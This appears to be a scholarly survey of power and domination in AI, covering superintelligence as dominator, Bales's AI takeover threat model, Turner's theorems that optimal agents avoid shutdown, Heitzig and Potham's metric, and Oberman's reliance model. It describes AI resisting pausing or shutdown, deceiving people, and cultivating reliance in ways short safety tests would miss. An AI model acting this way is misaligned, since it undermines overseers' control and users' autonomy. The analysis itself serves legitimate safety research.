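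Sparrow considers several possible solutions. The system might interfere only when this served our interests, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might first ask us what we want and listen to the answer. Sparrow replies that citizens must also be able to overthrow a government whose reasons fail to convince them, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Its designers might try to make it incapable of wanting to act against us. Sparrow doubts that they could, or that a system with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Luck reasonably objects that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

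*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) supports the point about overthrowing the system. A central bank can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change its mandate, and sometimes do. A legal right to override a superintelligence would be worth little if nobody could use it in practice. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but here the domination would come from the gap in capability, which no institutional reform would close.

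Luck replies that every reason Sparrow gives applies at least as well to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could also interfere in our choices and whom we could never remove. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the first, that we should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which a decadent humanity sets out to destroy alien civilizations, and thinks it would be better if a superintelligence had the power to stop us. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because children could not otherwise have adequate care and intimacy. Luck thinks we should want optimal freedom, which allows for a dominator that interferes only when doing so is right.

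Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and disputes only whether this would be bad. The concession seems right, and the example of the aliens shows that freedom can matter less than preventing an atrocity. But the comparisons with God and parents don't explain how we would know that the dominator is good. Luck's God is good by definition, but engineers would have to test whether a machine is good. Children eventually outgrow their parents' power, and until then a court can remove them from cruel parents. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

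Sparrow's argument also assumes that a superintelligence is possible and would be an agent, which is a separate dispute. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers it relatively clear that AI systems controlling armies and economies would dominate people in this potential sense, and so focuses on whether they would actively dominate them.

### Developers as masters

Maas's dissertation applies the idea of domination to AI systems already in use. It argues that in core sectors such as health care, developers dominate the people who depend on their systems, for three reasons. First, developers make the decisions that shape a system. Second, the system's opacity makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what it does. Third, the wider structure of society strengthens developers and makes it harder for everyone else to contest their choices.

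Maas illustrates the first two reasons with a bank that uses machine learning to decide on loans. An applicant depends on the bank and its software developers for approval, so they have power over her. Maas takes this link between dependence and power from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. If most past applications from her postal code failed, the system may learn to reject hers too, and she may never find out why. Maas claims only that this creates a potential for domination. How serious it is depends on whether she can go to another bank, how badly she needs the money, and whether the bank has made someone answerable for the system's decisions.

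By these standards, a hospital patient could be worse off than the loan applicant. If the only hospital in her region uses an AI system to decide who sees a specialist first, she can't go elsewhere for care, and she may not know the system exists.

However, much of this dependence existed before the software. Applicants needed the bank's approval when a clerk decided, and patients have long depended on doctors whose reasoning they could not follow. AI gives the developer influence too, and often makes decisions harder to explain. Whether the developer dominates patients also depends on whether it can still interfere. A firm that sold the hospital a fixed program has influenced who gets treated, but it can no longer interfere. A firm that can change the program remotely, without the hospital's consent, can interfere whenever it likes. Maas's argument is much stronger against the second firm.

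Since not everyone can become a developer, Maas wants ways to hold developers to account. Companies' internal checks are not enough, because they leave control with the same people. Outsiders should therefore audit the systems, and designers should let people contest the results.

A dispute about personalized AI advisers shows why republican theorists insist on outside checks. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that such advisers could be used to manipulate users who have much less power than the people behind the advisers. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honor it. But users who cannot make a developer honor the design still depend on the developer's goodwill.

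### Looking for unused power

To estimate how much unused power the hospital's patient-ranking system has, researchers need to find out what the system could do, what it has access to, and what patients and staff could do about it.

Capability tests address the first question. In a sealed copy of the hospital's network, testers could instruct the system to persuade volunteers playing nurses to move a patient down the list. If it succeeds, it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. The testers should also try instructions that the hospital would never give, since a new owner of the system's supplier might give them.

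An audit of permissions would assess access by listing every account the system can use and tracing what each one lets it do, including indirectly. For example, the system may have no permission to cancel an operation but be able to edit the risk score that another program uses to cancel operations. The audit should also cover the supplier, because a supplier that can install an update without the hospital's approval has access that may not appear on the hospital's own list.

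The third question calls for trials in which people try to refuse, reverse or replace the system:

- Some patients ask for a decision made without it, and researchers record how many get one and how much longer they wait.
- Testers insert known errors into a copy of the rankings and time how long staff take to find and undo them.
- The hospital runs randomly chosen clinics without the system, or with a competitor's, and compares the results.

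Such trials need repeating. If staff can rank patients themselves in the first year but have forgotten how by the fourth, the hospital can no longer do without the system, even though its contract still allows it to cancel. The trials also show what happens when the system and its supplier cooperate, but reveal less about a supplier that wants to keep the hospital as a customer or a system that can resist being replaced.

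A clean record cannot replace these checks. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 of the system's decisions and find no improper interference. If the decisions are independent and the reviewers would have noticed any interference, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This estimate helps predict next week's decisions under the same conditions. But a power is a capacity to act in conditions that may not have occurred yet, such as a change of owner or a contract dispute, and reviewers cannot tell from the record what the system could do in those conditions.

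A record with no interference doesn't show whether the system lacked the ability to interfere, had the ability but lacked the access, or had both but nobody had yet had a reason to use them. Even a supplier that planned to exploit its position later would have good reason to behave well until then. A single proven case of interference is more informative, because it shows that someone had the power to interfere. For republican theorists, it would still matter whether patients could stop the supplier from interfering, even if it were certain never to try.

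## Whether power gained by AI is power lost by humans

People who warn of an AI takeover often conclude that humans will become powerless simply because AI systems will become very powerful. The philosopher Bales thinks this inference uses the word "power" in two senses. He asks what else would have to be true for humans to lose power as AI gains it, and he doesn't conclude that people have nothing to fear.

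### Why most goals give a reason to seek power

Bales takes his definition of power from Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the risk of an AI takeover. On this definition, power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money, computing technology and energy technology. For example, more computers could help both a system that designs drugs and a system that forecasts the weather.

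Writers on AI risk call the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power "instrumental convergence", and some researchers have tried to prove versions of it as theorems. These writers expect some AI systems to be goal-driven, meaning that they choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Developers may design systems that way, or training may make them so unintentionally. Many of these systems would then seek power, and they might never have enough, since more money, for example, is usually more useful. They could succeed if they outnumbered people, surpassed them at many tasks and already ran parts of the economy and the armed forces. The argument also assumes that developers won't have found a way to give the systems goals that include respect for human well-being.

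Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this argument under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and note that it depends on certain assumptions. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. But he grants that AI systems will seek and gain power, and asks what would follow for people.

### Two senses of power in one argument

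The quick argument is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and AI systems will gain power, so other parties, probably including people, will lose it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is false of the kind of power the second is about. The first premise is true of domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over someone, because domination requires a victim. But the second premise, on Carlsmith's definition, is about "power to", which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may get rich and be able to do more, and her patients will be able to do more too.

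Even power over someone does not necessarily disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honorable basketball coach, who sets the training and picks the positions with the players' consent and for their benefit. Chambers (2016) similarly argues in *Transforming Power* that people in authority can use power over others to empower them, for instance by bringing them together and asking them questions.

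To close the gap, Dung claims in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what people want), so AI systems with such goals would try to do it. Adding this claim makes the argument valid, but the premise still has to be shown to be true. Most of Bales's paper concerns the conditions under which a similar premise would be true.

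### Three ways to be disempowered

Bales distinguishes three things people might suffer: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. People are dominated when AI systems have illegitimate power over them. They are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build a good life, which includes the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Humanity under a single human dictator would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be making those decisions.

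An AI system might seek power over people to use their labor, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Whether this would be domination depends partly on what makes power illegitimate. If a system grows rich and pays people well to work for it, one could argue that, because they benefit, it doesn't dominate them. Bales thinks it would still dominate them if it acted for its own ends and benefited them only incidentally.

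People could do paid work for an AI system without having their lives ruined, and the system might only have to restrict a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, to keep people from threatening it. Incapacitation becomes much more likely if the system has what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal might advise on one trade within the next minute. One with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. It would then have reason to extract as much work from people as it could, to treat even minor interference as a threat, and to control the direction of civilization, which the narrow system could ignore.

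| | If AI gains power over people | If AI gains only power to |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Likely if people are still useful or threatening and force works better than trade | Follows if AI uses its abilities to control people |
| Incapacitation | Also needs broad goals | Needs broad goals, but people need not be useful or threatening |
| Disenfranchisement | Also needs broad goals | Needs broad goals, but people may keep good lives |

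### Usefulness, threat and trade

The case for AI systems seeking power over people depends on their capabilities falling in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people, and a very strong one may have little reason to, since it could do the work better itself and people would pose little threat to it. If capabilities improve gradually, AI will probably pass through the middle range. But the range may not exist, because any system that could control people might already be too capable to need them. The control might also last only until the system no longer needs human workers.

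An AI system would also have reason to use force against people only if it gained more that way than by trading with them. A country can get what another country produces by conquering it or by buying its goods, and war harms even the winner. People might retaliate against an AI system that attacked them, using whatever other AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems were competing for power, people could also ally with some against the rest.

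The presence of several AI systems would give people possible allies, but it would also give each system other trading partners. Bales cites 2008 research by Philippe Martin and two colleagues, who concluded that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. Bales suggests that trade might therefore keep the peace best in a world with just one advanced AI system. Trade can also be a means of control, as critics of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have long complained.

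### Losing out to a system that ignores people

An AI system could disempower people without controlling anyone. Resources such as land and energy are a common source of "power to", and some are scarce. If a system with an unlimited goal bought or seized nearly all of them, people would lack what they need to live well. This would happen whether or not people were useful or threatening to the system, so this route to incapacitation does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the argument to human bodies, which are made of atoms a system could use for something else. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have such broad goals.

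Bales also imagines a milder outcome, in which people keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. The systems might leave Earth alone out of minimal concern for people, or because people had weapons destructive enough to make an attack too risky. People would be neither dominated nor incapacitated, but they would have no say in most of civilization's future. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, since that depends partly on whether the outcome is bad.

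He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if writers who expect the worst, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, are right that AI systems will be vastly more capable than people and will pursue unlimited goals. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Two cases that Bales sets aside

This argument relies heavily on AI systems having broad goals, but Bales admits that many systems with narrow goals could together do what one ambitious system would do, as a plague of locusts can strip a field. One system that buys electricity for its own modest task is harmless, but a million of them could price households out of the market, even if none had goals involving households. Bales does not model such interactions, which he thinks would take a separate paper. Narrow goals are less reassuring than they seem, because testing each system's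 goals separately could miss the danger.

In the other case, an AI system shapes what people believe and want, so that they steer civilization where the system would have taken it. This is Lukes's third dimension of power. Bales says it isn't disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. Yet if people would have chosen differently without the system's influence, their control over the outcome may be mostly nominal.

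Bales considers only takeovers in which AI systems actively seize power. He leaves out cases in which people use AI to seize power for themselves, or gradually lose influence as AI makes the world too complex for them to understand.

### Whether there is a fixed amount of power

The question of whether one party's gain in power must be another's loss is much older than AI. In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small, privileged class was accumulating power in the United States. Talcott Parsons replied in 1957 that Mills treated power as zero-sum, a fixed quantity that one party can gain only if another loses it.

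Parsons thought power was like wealth, which a society has to produce before anyone can divide it. Read (2011) explains the analogy in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank's loans pay for investments that enlarge the economy. In the same way, citizens who commit themselves to obeying the law and supporting new policies give their government the power to pursue shared goals. Parsons's example was the New Deal. Power can also shrink, as credit does in a bank run, and he thought the accusations of the McCarthy era had this effect because they destroyed trust. According to the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power*, Parsons called A's power over B the distributive aspect of power, and the power of A and B together the collective aspect.

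Parsons was right that power has no fixed total. Baldwin points out that even power over others can grow on both sides. When two countries start to depend on each other's exports, each becomes more able to influence the other. But none of this refutes Mills. If people could add up power like money, which Dahl doubted, a society's total might rise from 100 to 150 while the elite's power rose from 30 to 100 and everyone else's fell from 70 to 50.

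Read similarly complains that Parsons never explained how a gain for the whole system reaches the people in it. This is like tracking a country's total output without knowing what the typical household earns. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's idea to describe how the first states arose around 3000 BC. He thought they created enormous collective power, but that most of their inhabitants lost by it because they could no longer leave. Anthony Giddens had objected in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace. Anyone who forecasts that AI will greatly increase what humanity can do is open to the same complaint unless they also say who will be able to do it.

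### Power with others

The philosopher Hannah Arendt separated power from conflict more than Parsons did. She defined power as the human ability "to act in concert", which belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Read values her attention to public life but objects to her treating power and violence as opposites. Arendt credited the Vietnamese guerrillas' success against the American military to their organization, although they also used violence very effectively.

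Allen calls the ability to act with others for shared ends "power with". In *Rethinking Power* (1998), she argued that feminist theorists had one-sidedly treated power as either domination or empowerment, and that understanding women's experience requires an account that includes both. Bales mentions in a note that disenfranchisement is related to a loss of power with others.

People's power to act together can fall while each person's abilities rise. Suppose the tenants of a badly run building used to meet regularly to deal with their landlord. Each now has an AI assistant that writes excellent letters and gets small repairs done quickly, so they stop meeting. Each tenant can do more alone than before, but when the landlord announces a large rent increase, nobody is in a position to organize a rent strike. The assistants could equally well have helped them organize. Researchers would have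 to count joint actions as well as repairs to find out which happens.

### More ability and less influence

Suppose a port authority divides 100 meters of quay between fishing boats and tour boats in proportion to the number of sound technical reports it gets from each side. The fishers manage four reports a year and the tour companies six, so the fishers get 40 meters.

Then both sides start using the same AI tool. The fishers can now produce eight reports. The tour companies have more data and more staff to check drafts, so they produce 32. The tool also helps the fishers predict catches and repair engines, and each of them can do more than before, but their share of the reports has fallen from 40 to 20 percent.

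| | Before the tool | With the tool | With the tool and a longer quay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers' reports | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Tour companies' reports | 6 | 32 | 32 |
| Fishers' share of reports | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Total quay | 100 m | 100 m | 300 m |
| Quay for fishing boats | 40 m | 20 m | 60 m |

In the last column, the tool has also made construction so cheap that the authority can triple the quay's length. The fishers end up with more room than they started with, despite their smaller share. If they care only about mooring space, they have no reason to regret the tool.

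Now suppose the authority must decide whether to dredge a channel for cruise ships, and it sides with whoever submits more than half of the reports. Dredging would destroy the fishing grounds, and a longer quay would not make up for that loss. Before the tool, the fishers could stop the dredging by winning over companies responsible for a little more than 10 percent of the reports, but now they need companies responsible for more than 30 percent.

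According to Read, Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good, which others can have too. In an earlier work, Hobbes had defined power as the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers cancel out when they conflict. The fishers have gained power under the first definition and lost it under the second.

Relative power matters most when one decision binds everyone and people want different things. Many of the choices that steer a society are like this, such as whether to go to war or which technologies to allow. Mills had these choices in mind when he wrote, in *The Structure of Power in American Society*, that power has to do with decisions about the arrangements under which people live. If most of the 32 reports came from AI systems with aims of their own, the people at the port could be much more capable than their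 parents and still have little say over the port's future.

Absolute power also matters because it can guarantee a minimum. In Bales's galaxy example, people control a tiny share of all resources but keep Earth because they could do unacceptable damage to an attacker. Having a small share is also less harmful if the share can grow again. The political theorist Mark Haugaard argues that democratic rules increase everyone's power because the losers of one election may win the next, though Read points out that this depends on a real chance of winning. If the tour companies also want to protect the fishing grounds, the fishers may get the decision they want by luck, without having any influence.

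A survey that asked the fishers whether AI had made them more capable would record only gains. Researchers could detect the loss only by counting how many of their disputes each side won over several years, much as Dahl did in New Haven.

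## Mathematical measures of power

Counting who won each dispute shows who had power, but only after the disputes are over. Some researchers instead calculate power in advance, from a description of what people and machines could do next. To write the formula, they have to decide whose goals count and whether having options is valuable in itself, which a verbal theory can leave vague.

### States, actions and policies

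Most of these measures start from a simplified model of the world called a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. An action is something an agent can do in a state, and it leads to another state, either with certainty or with some probability. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "if the battery is low, go to the charger".

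A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its full amount, and a reward two steps away for 81 percent. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it brings, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

### POWER and the theorem about it

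Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of power as something useful for many goals into a formula. They call their measure POWER, in capitals. To calculate it for a state, one assumes a spread of possible reward functions, finds the best value an agent could attain under each, and takes the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V\*(s) − R(s))

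V\*(s) is the value of the optimal policy starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a woman in a hallway is about to enter a room and stay there. If each room's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, a hallway with one door has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single room. With two doors, she can choose the better room, which is worth 2/3 on average. With four doors, POWER is 4/5. POWER measures a disposition because it depends on what she could get, not on which door she opens.

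The theorem concerns agents that behave optimally. Suppose a robot can end up cleaning, charging or permanently switched off, and only the long run matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. More generally, whenever being off is best, swapping its reward with that of charging makes staying on best, so being off can't be optimal under more assignments than staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that similar swaps exist in many much larger environments, and concluded that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down.

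*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, strengthened the earlier result. The earlier paper's main example has four states where an agent can remain, one of which is being switched off. The original theorem showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of reward functions, and the new one raised that minimum to three quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of situations, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

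Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, while trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### The objection about assumed goals

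Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can infer little from the theorem about how an actual agent will behave. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He contends that an argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI systems would sacrifice everything else for power.

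He also imagines a world in which Dreamland replaces the switched-off state. Dreamland is a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and in each one the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go there. Defenders could accept this, but then developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

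To see why this matters, suppose the robot could choose which of 100 shelves to be stored on after it is switched off. There are now 102 final states, and if all their rewards differ, being off is optimal for about 98 percent of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. Nobody would expect extra shelves to make a real robot want to be switched off.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favor power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he tries to state what he considers an important kernel of truth in it. But he says that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options, so a general tendency to seek power wouldn't help predict what the agent does.

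*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) summarizes both philosophers' objection as the claim that the theorem's result depends on the assumed spread of goals. This summary is slightly unfair, because the theorem holds for any initial spread. But "most" means most of the ways of shuffling that spread, each counted equally, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem shows that a machine can have a reason to seek power without a human-like lust for it, but it does not give the probability that a trained system will seek power.

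### Empowerment as information

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced in 2005, measures power without reference to goals. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the states that follow. Engineers use "channel capacity" to mean the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. The woman in the hallway could use her choice of door to send a message to someone who sees only which room she ends up in. If the four doors each lead to a different room, she can send one of four messages, which is 2 bits of information. If two doors lead to one room and two to another, she can send only 1 bit, because the observer can't tell which of the two doors she used.

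Unreliable actions reduce the capacity. If there are two rooms and she ends up in the wrong one 10 percent of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If a coin toss decides the room whatever she does, the capacity is zero.

Because empowerment ignores goals, it can give strange results. A prisoner with ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns of light and so has 10 bits of empowerment, while someone choosing freely among eight careers has only 3 bits. The measure has still had some practical success. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents that minimized a human player's empowerment became adversaries, while agents that maximized it became helpful. But Oberman cites later work in which an assistant that empowered one person disempowered bystanders.

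### Heitzig and Potham's metric

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure of human power that an AI system could try to increase. The measure is roughly the number of different goals a person can attain. The system doesn't need information about which goals the person has, but it does need a model of how people act when they have a given goal, including their mistakes and their expectations of one another.

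For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that the person would attain it, discounted for delay. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham favor squaring), adds up the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm to get a figure in bits. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options. Two goals the person can attain for certain give a sum of 2, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give a sum of 1.

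The three measures can be compared in the hallway example. The figures ignore delay, treat each room as one possible goal, and assume that the woman always picks the best door for her goal:

| Her situation | POWER | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, her choice | 0.80 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two rooms, her choice | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two rooms, wrong one 10% of the time | 0.63 | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
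| One room | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two rooms, a coin toss decides | 0.50 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

POWER never reaches zero here, because it includes the reward she can expect even when she has no choice. Oberman objects that POWER therefore mixes control with luck. Heitzig and Potham's metric falls below zero when chance determines the outcome, and they interpret the negative value as power that "nature" has over her.

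The metric then combines the figures for different people in a way that protects those with the least power. At one setting of the formula, if four people each have only two options, no gain to three of them can make up for leaving the fourth with only one. Further steps combine power over time and across uncertain futures. The system usually takes the actions that score best but sometimes takes others, as a precaution against errors in the metric.

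Heitzig and Potham work out what such a system would do in several small models. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If people gave the wrong command 10 percent of the time, it would ask for confirmation once before acting. It would also commit publicly to how it will behave, since people can plan better when they know what to expect.

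They also list less welcome effects. The system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would lead to a worse outcome for everyone. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, since that would permanently end its help, and it might not even let them pause it. In one simulation, it allowed pausing only if it expected people to press the pause button less than about one time in eleven. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance through discoveries that only it can understand. It might also shift power from some people to others, or from one period to another.

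Heitzig and Potham question whether these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they raise total human power as measured by the metric. But they also say the metric almost certainly misses some important aspects of power. For example, deceiving people so that they coordinate better is close to what Lukes called the third dimension of power, yet it could count as a gain for the people deceived under the metric. Similarly, an AI that gained power faster than people did could leave them in the position of the fishers at the port, able to do more but with less say.

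### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman models an AI system that gives advice but can't act. Researchers call such a system an oracle, and some have hoped it would be safe because people could always ignore its advice. He asks what happens if people ignore the advice less and less as they keep using the system.

The model's central quantity is reliance (ε), the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. Suppose a commuter would take the coast road every day without advice, and her reliance on a navigation app is 0.3. Each morning she has a 30 percent chance of taking the road the app recommends and a 70 percent chance of taking the coast road whatever the app recommends.

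Oberman defines the person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For each thing the person might care about, Oberman finds the best plan she could follow without using the advice, assumes the adviser sends the messages that are worst for her, and calculates the value she would still get. If a day on the coast road is worth 1 to the commuter and one on the motorway is worth 0, she can guarantee an average of 0.7 per day. She may get much more from a kind adviser, but the guarantee stays at 0.7 because she couldn't resist if the adviser stopped being kind. Oberman takes this from the republican idea of domination.

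The adviser's power is how far it can move the person from what she would do without it. Oberman measures this by the largest change the adviser could make to the probability of any event. In this example, it could raise the chance of a motorway trip on a given day from 0 to 0.3, so its power over that day is 0.3. Harmful changes count as much as helpful ones, because the purpose is to measure a threat.

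He proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done on her own, then as reliance rises, the adviser's power never falls and the person's guarantee never rises. Without this condition, greater reliance can reduce the adviser's power. For example, if the app could only recommend the motorway but gained from trips on the coast road, it would do better with a commuter who ignored its advice.

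### How reliance grows

Reliance changes from one round to the next according to the equation

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

The first term is the reliance that remains after a share δ of it fades. The second is the reliance added by a message that cultivates it, for example by being flattering or especially engaging. Such a message converts a share η of the behavior that did not yet follow the advice. Growth slows as reliance rises because less behavior is left to convert.

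Suppose reliance starts at 0.10, with η = 0.10 and δ = 0.02. Reliance is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.188 after one round and 0.98 × 0.188 + 0.10 × 0.812 = 0.265 after two. If the adviser keeps cultivating it, reliance approaches η/(η + δ) = 0.10/0.12 = 0.833, where the amount that fades each round equals the amount added.

| Round | Reliance | What the commuter can guarantee per day |
|---|---|---|
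| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.735 |
| 10 | 0.629 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.776 | 0.224 |
| In the long run | 0.833 | 0.167 |

Reliance fades more slowly than it grows. If the adviser stopped cultivating after round 20, reliance would take about 34 rounds to fall by half.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

An adviser rewarded for users' approval has a reason to cultivate reliance if users who rely on it approve more readily. In Oberman's model, the adviser chooses in each round between the most helpful answer and a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The message that builds reliance earns less approval in the current round but slightly more in every later round.

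In the paper's example, a cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 and converts 1 percent of the remaining behavior to reliance (η = 0.01). Reliance does not fade during a session and returns to zero afterwards. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A cultivating message in the first round therefore adds 0.01 to approval in each later round, before discounting. In a session of 15 rounds, these gains total about 0.097 after discounting, just less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds, they total about 0.102. The optimal adviser therefore never cultivates reliance in a session of 15 rounds but does in one of 16.

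The incentive begins at this threshold, where the harm is tiny. In a session of sixteen rounds, cultivation benefits the adviser only in the first, so reliance never exceeds 1 percent. The danger comes from much longer relationships. With the same figures but an endless session, the optimal adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until about 47 percent of the person's behavior followed the advice. If γ were 0.99 instead, it would continue until about 90 percent did. A safety test of short conversations would not reveal the problem with this adviser.

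### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman distinguishes the loss in what a person can guarantee from her current position from the harm of having already been steered into a worse one, such as a bad mortgage. He subtracts an amount if the adviser is actually helping. The safeguards he considers affect these two losses differently.

Checking the adviser once, before release, limits neither. A tester might confirm that users currently ignore it, but that finding can be badly wrong a year later if they have started following its advice. The tester might also confirm that no message can change behavior by more than users' current reliance, but this check can never fail, because the limit always holds in the model.

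A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee a person can lose. An office might impose one by having staff make every fifth decision without advice, to keep reliance at or below 80 percent. But even a low cap may allow a large loss over time. With γ at 0.9, Oberman's formula for a cap of 5 percent only ensures that the loss stays below half of the most a person could have had. A cap also does not undo harm already done. If the adviser pushes toward an irreversible mistake every round, a person who follows it only 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of making that mistake within 50 rounds.

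Regularly wiping the adviser's memory and the reliance that has built up removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, provided the sessions are short enough. It doesn't stop an adviser that cultivates reliance for some other reason, and it can't undo past steering. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice along with bad, and a system without a memory can't learn what a user needs. A wipe also may not work on people, because deleting a chatbot's records doesn't make its users forget that they trust it.

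### What the model leaves out

Oberman's model treats a person's preferences as fixed, so it can't represent preference-shaping power. Oberman leaves changing preferences to future work. If the app gradually persuaded the commuter to prefer the motorway, she would take it without relying on the app. She would be worse off by her original preferences, but ε could be zero.

The model also leaves out the possibility that people reason from advice. The commuter either obeys the app or does what she would have done anyway. She never infers that the app is avoiding traffic on the coast road and then chooses a third route. Someone who can learn from advice like this can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, and possibly more, so the model may overestimate the loss. Oberman leaves open whether such a person's guarantee always falls as her reliance rises.

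The person in Oberman's model cannot choose when to obey. At a reliance of 0.8, she follows bad advice as often as good, however obvious the error. Real users may follow a navigation app through an unfamiliar town but refuse an instruction to drive into a lake. Oberman deliberately assumes the worst case, so what he calls the guarantee is a lower limit on what an attentive person could secure.

The model also leaves out the loss of skills. Its baseline is how well the person could originally manage alone, but people who stop navigating for themselves may forget how, and neither a cap nor a memory wipe would restore that ability. A single figure for reliance hides differences between topics as well, since many people would trust a chatbot with a recipe but not with a diagnosis.

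### Which theory each measure captures

POWER and empowerment both measure "power to." Both can be calculated for an agent on its own, so neither by itself shows whether anyone has "power over" anyone else. Heitzig and Potham's metric also measures "power to," in the tradition of Sen, who judges people's welfare by the lives they are able to lead. The metric counts the AI's behavior among the things that affect what a person can attain, but does not treat that behavior as an exercise of power over the person.

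Oberman's measures describe a relation between two parties. He identifies the adviser's power with Dahl's definition, which fits well because both compare what a person does with what she would otherwise have done. He matches the decline in what the commuter can guarantee to Bachrach and Baratz's agenda power, which is less convincing. She loses her guarantee because she complies, and nothing in the model keeps an option from occurring to her. The decline better matches domination, since it happens whether or not the adviser misuses its position. Lukes's third dimension lies outside the model, as Oberman says.

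### Whether real data could supply the numbers

Calculating POWER requires a complete map of possible states and a distribution of goals. A researcher can have both for a video game, but for a city council the result would depend largely on what the researcher chose to count as a separate state. Empowerment doesn't require goals, and a researcher could estimate it for a simple device from records of actions and results. For people, it also depends on how the researcher defines the states. For example, the prisoner's empowerment falls from 10 bits to zero if the researcher records only whether he is in his cell.

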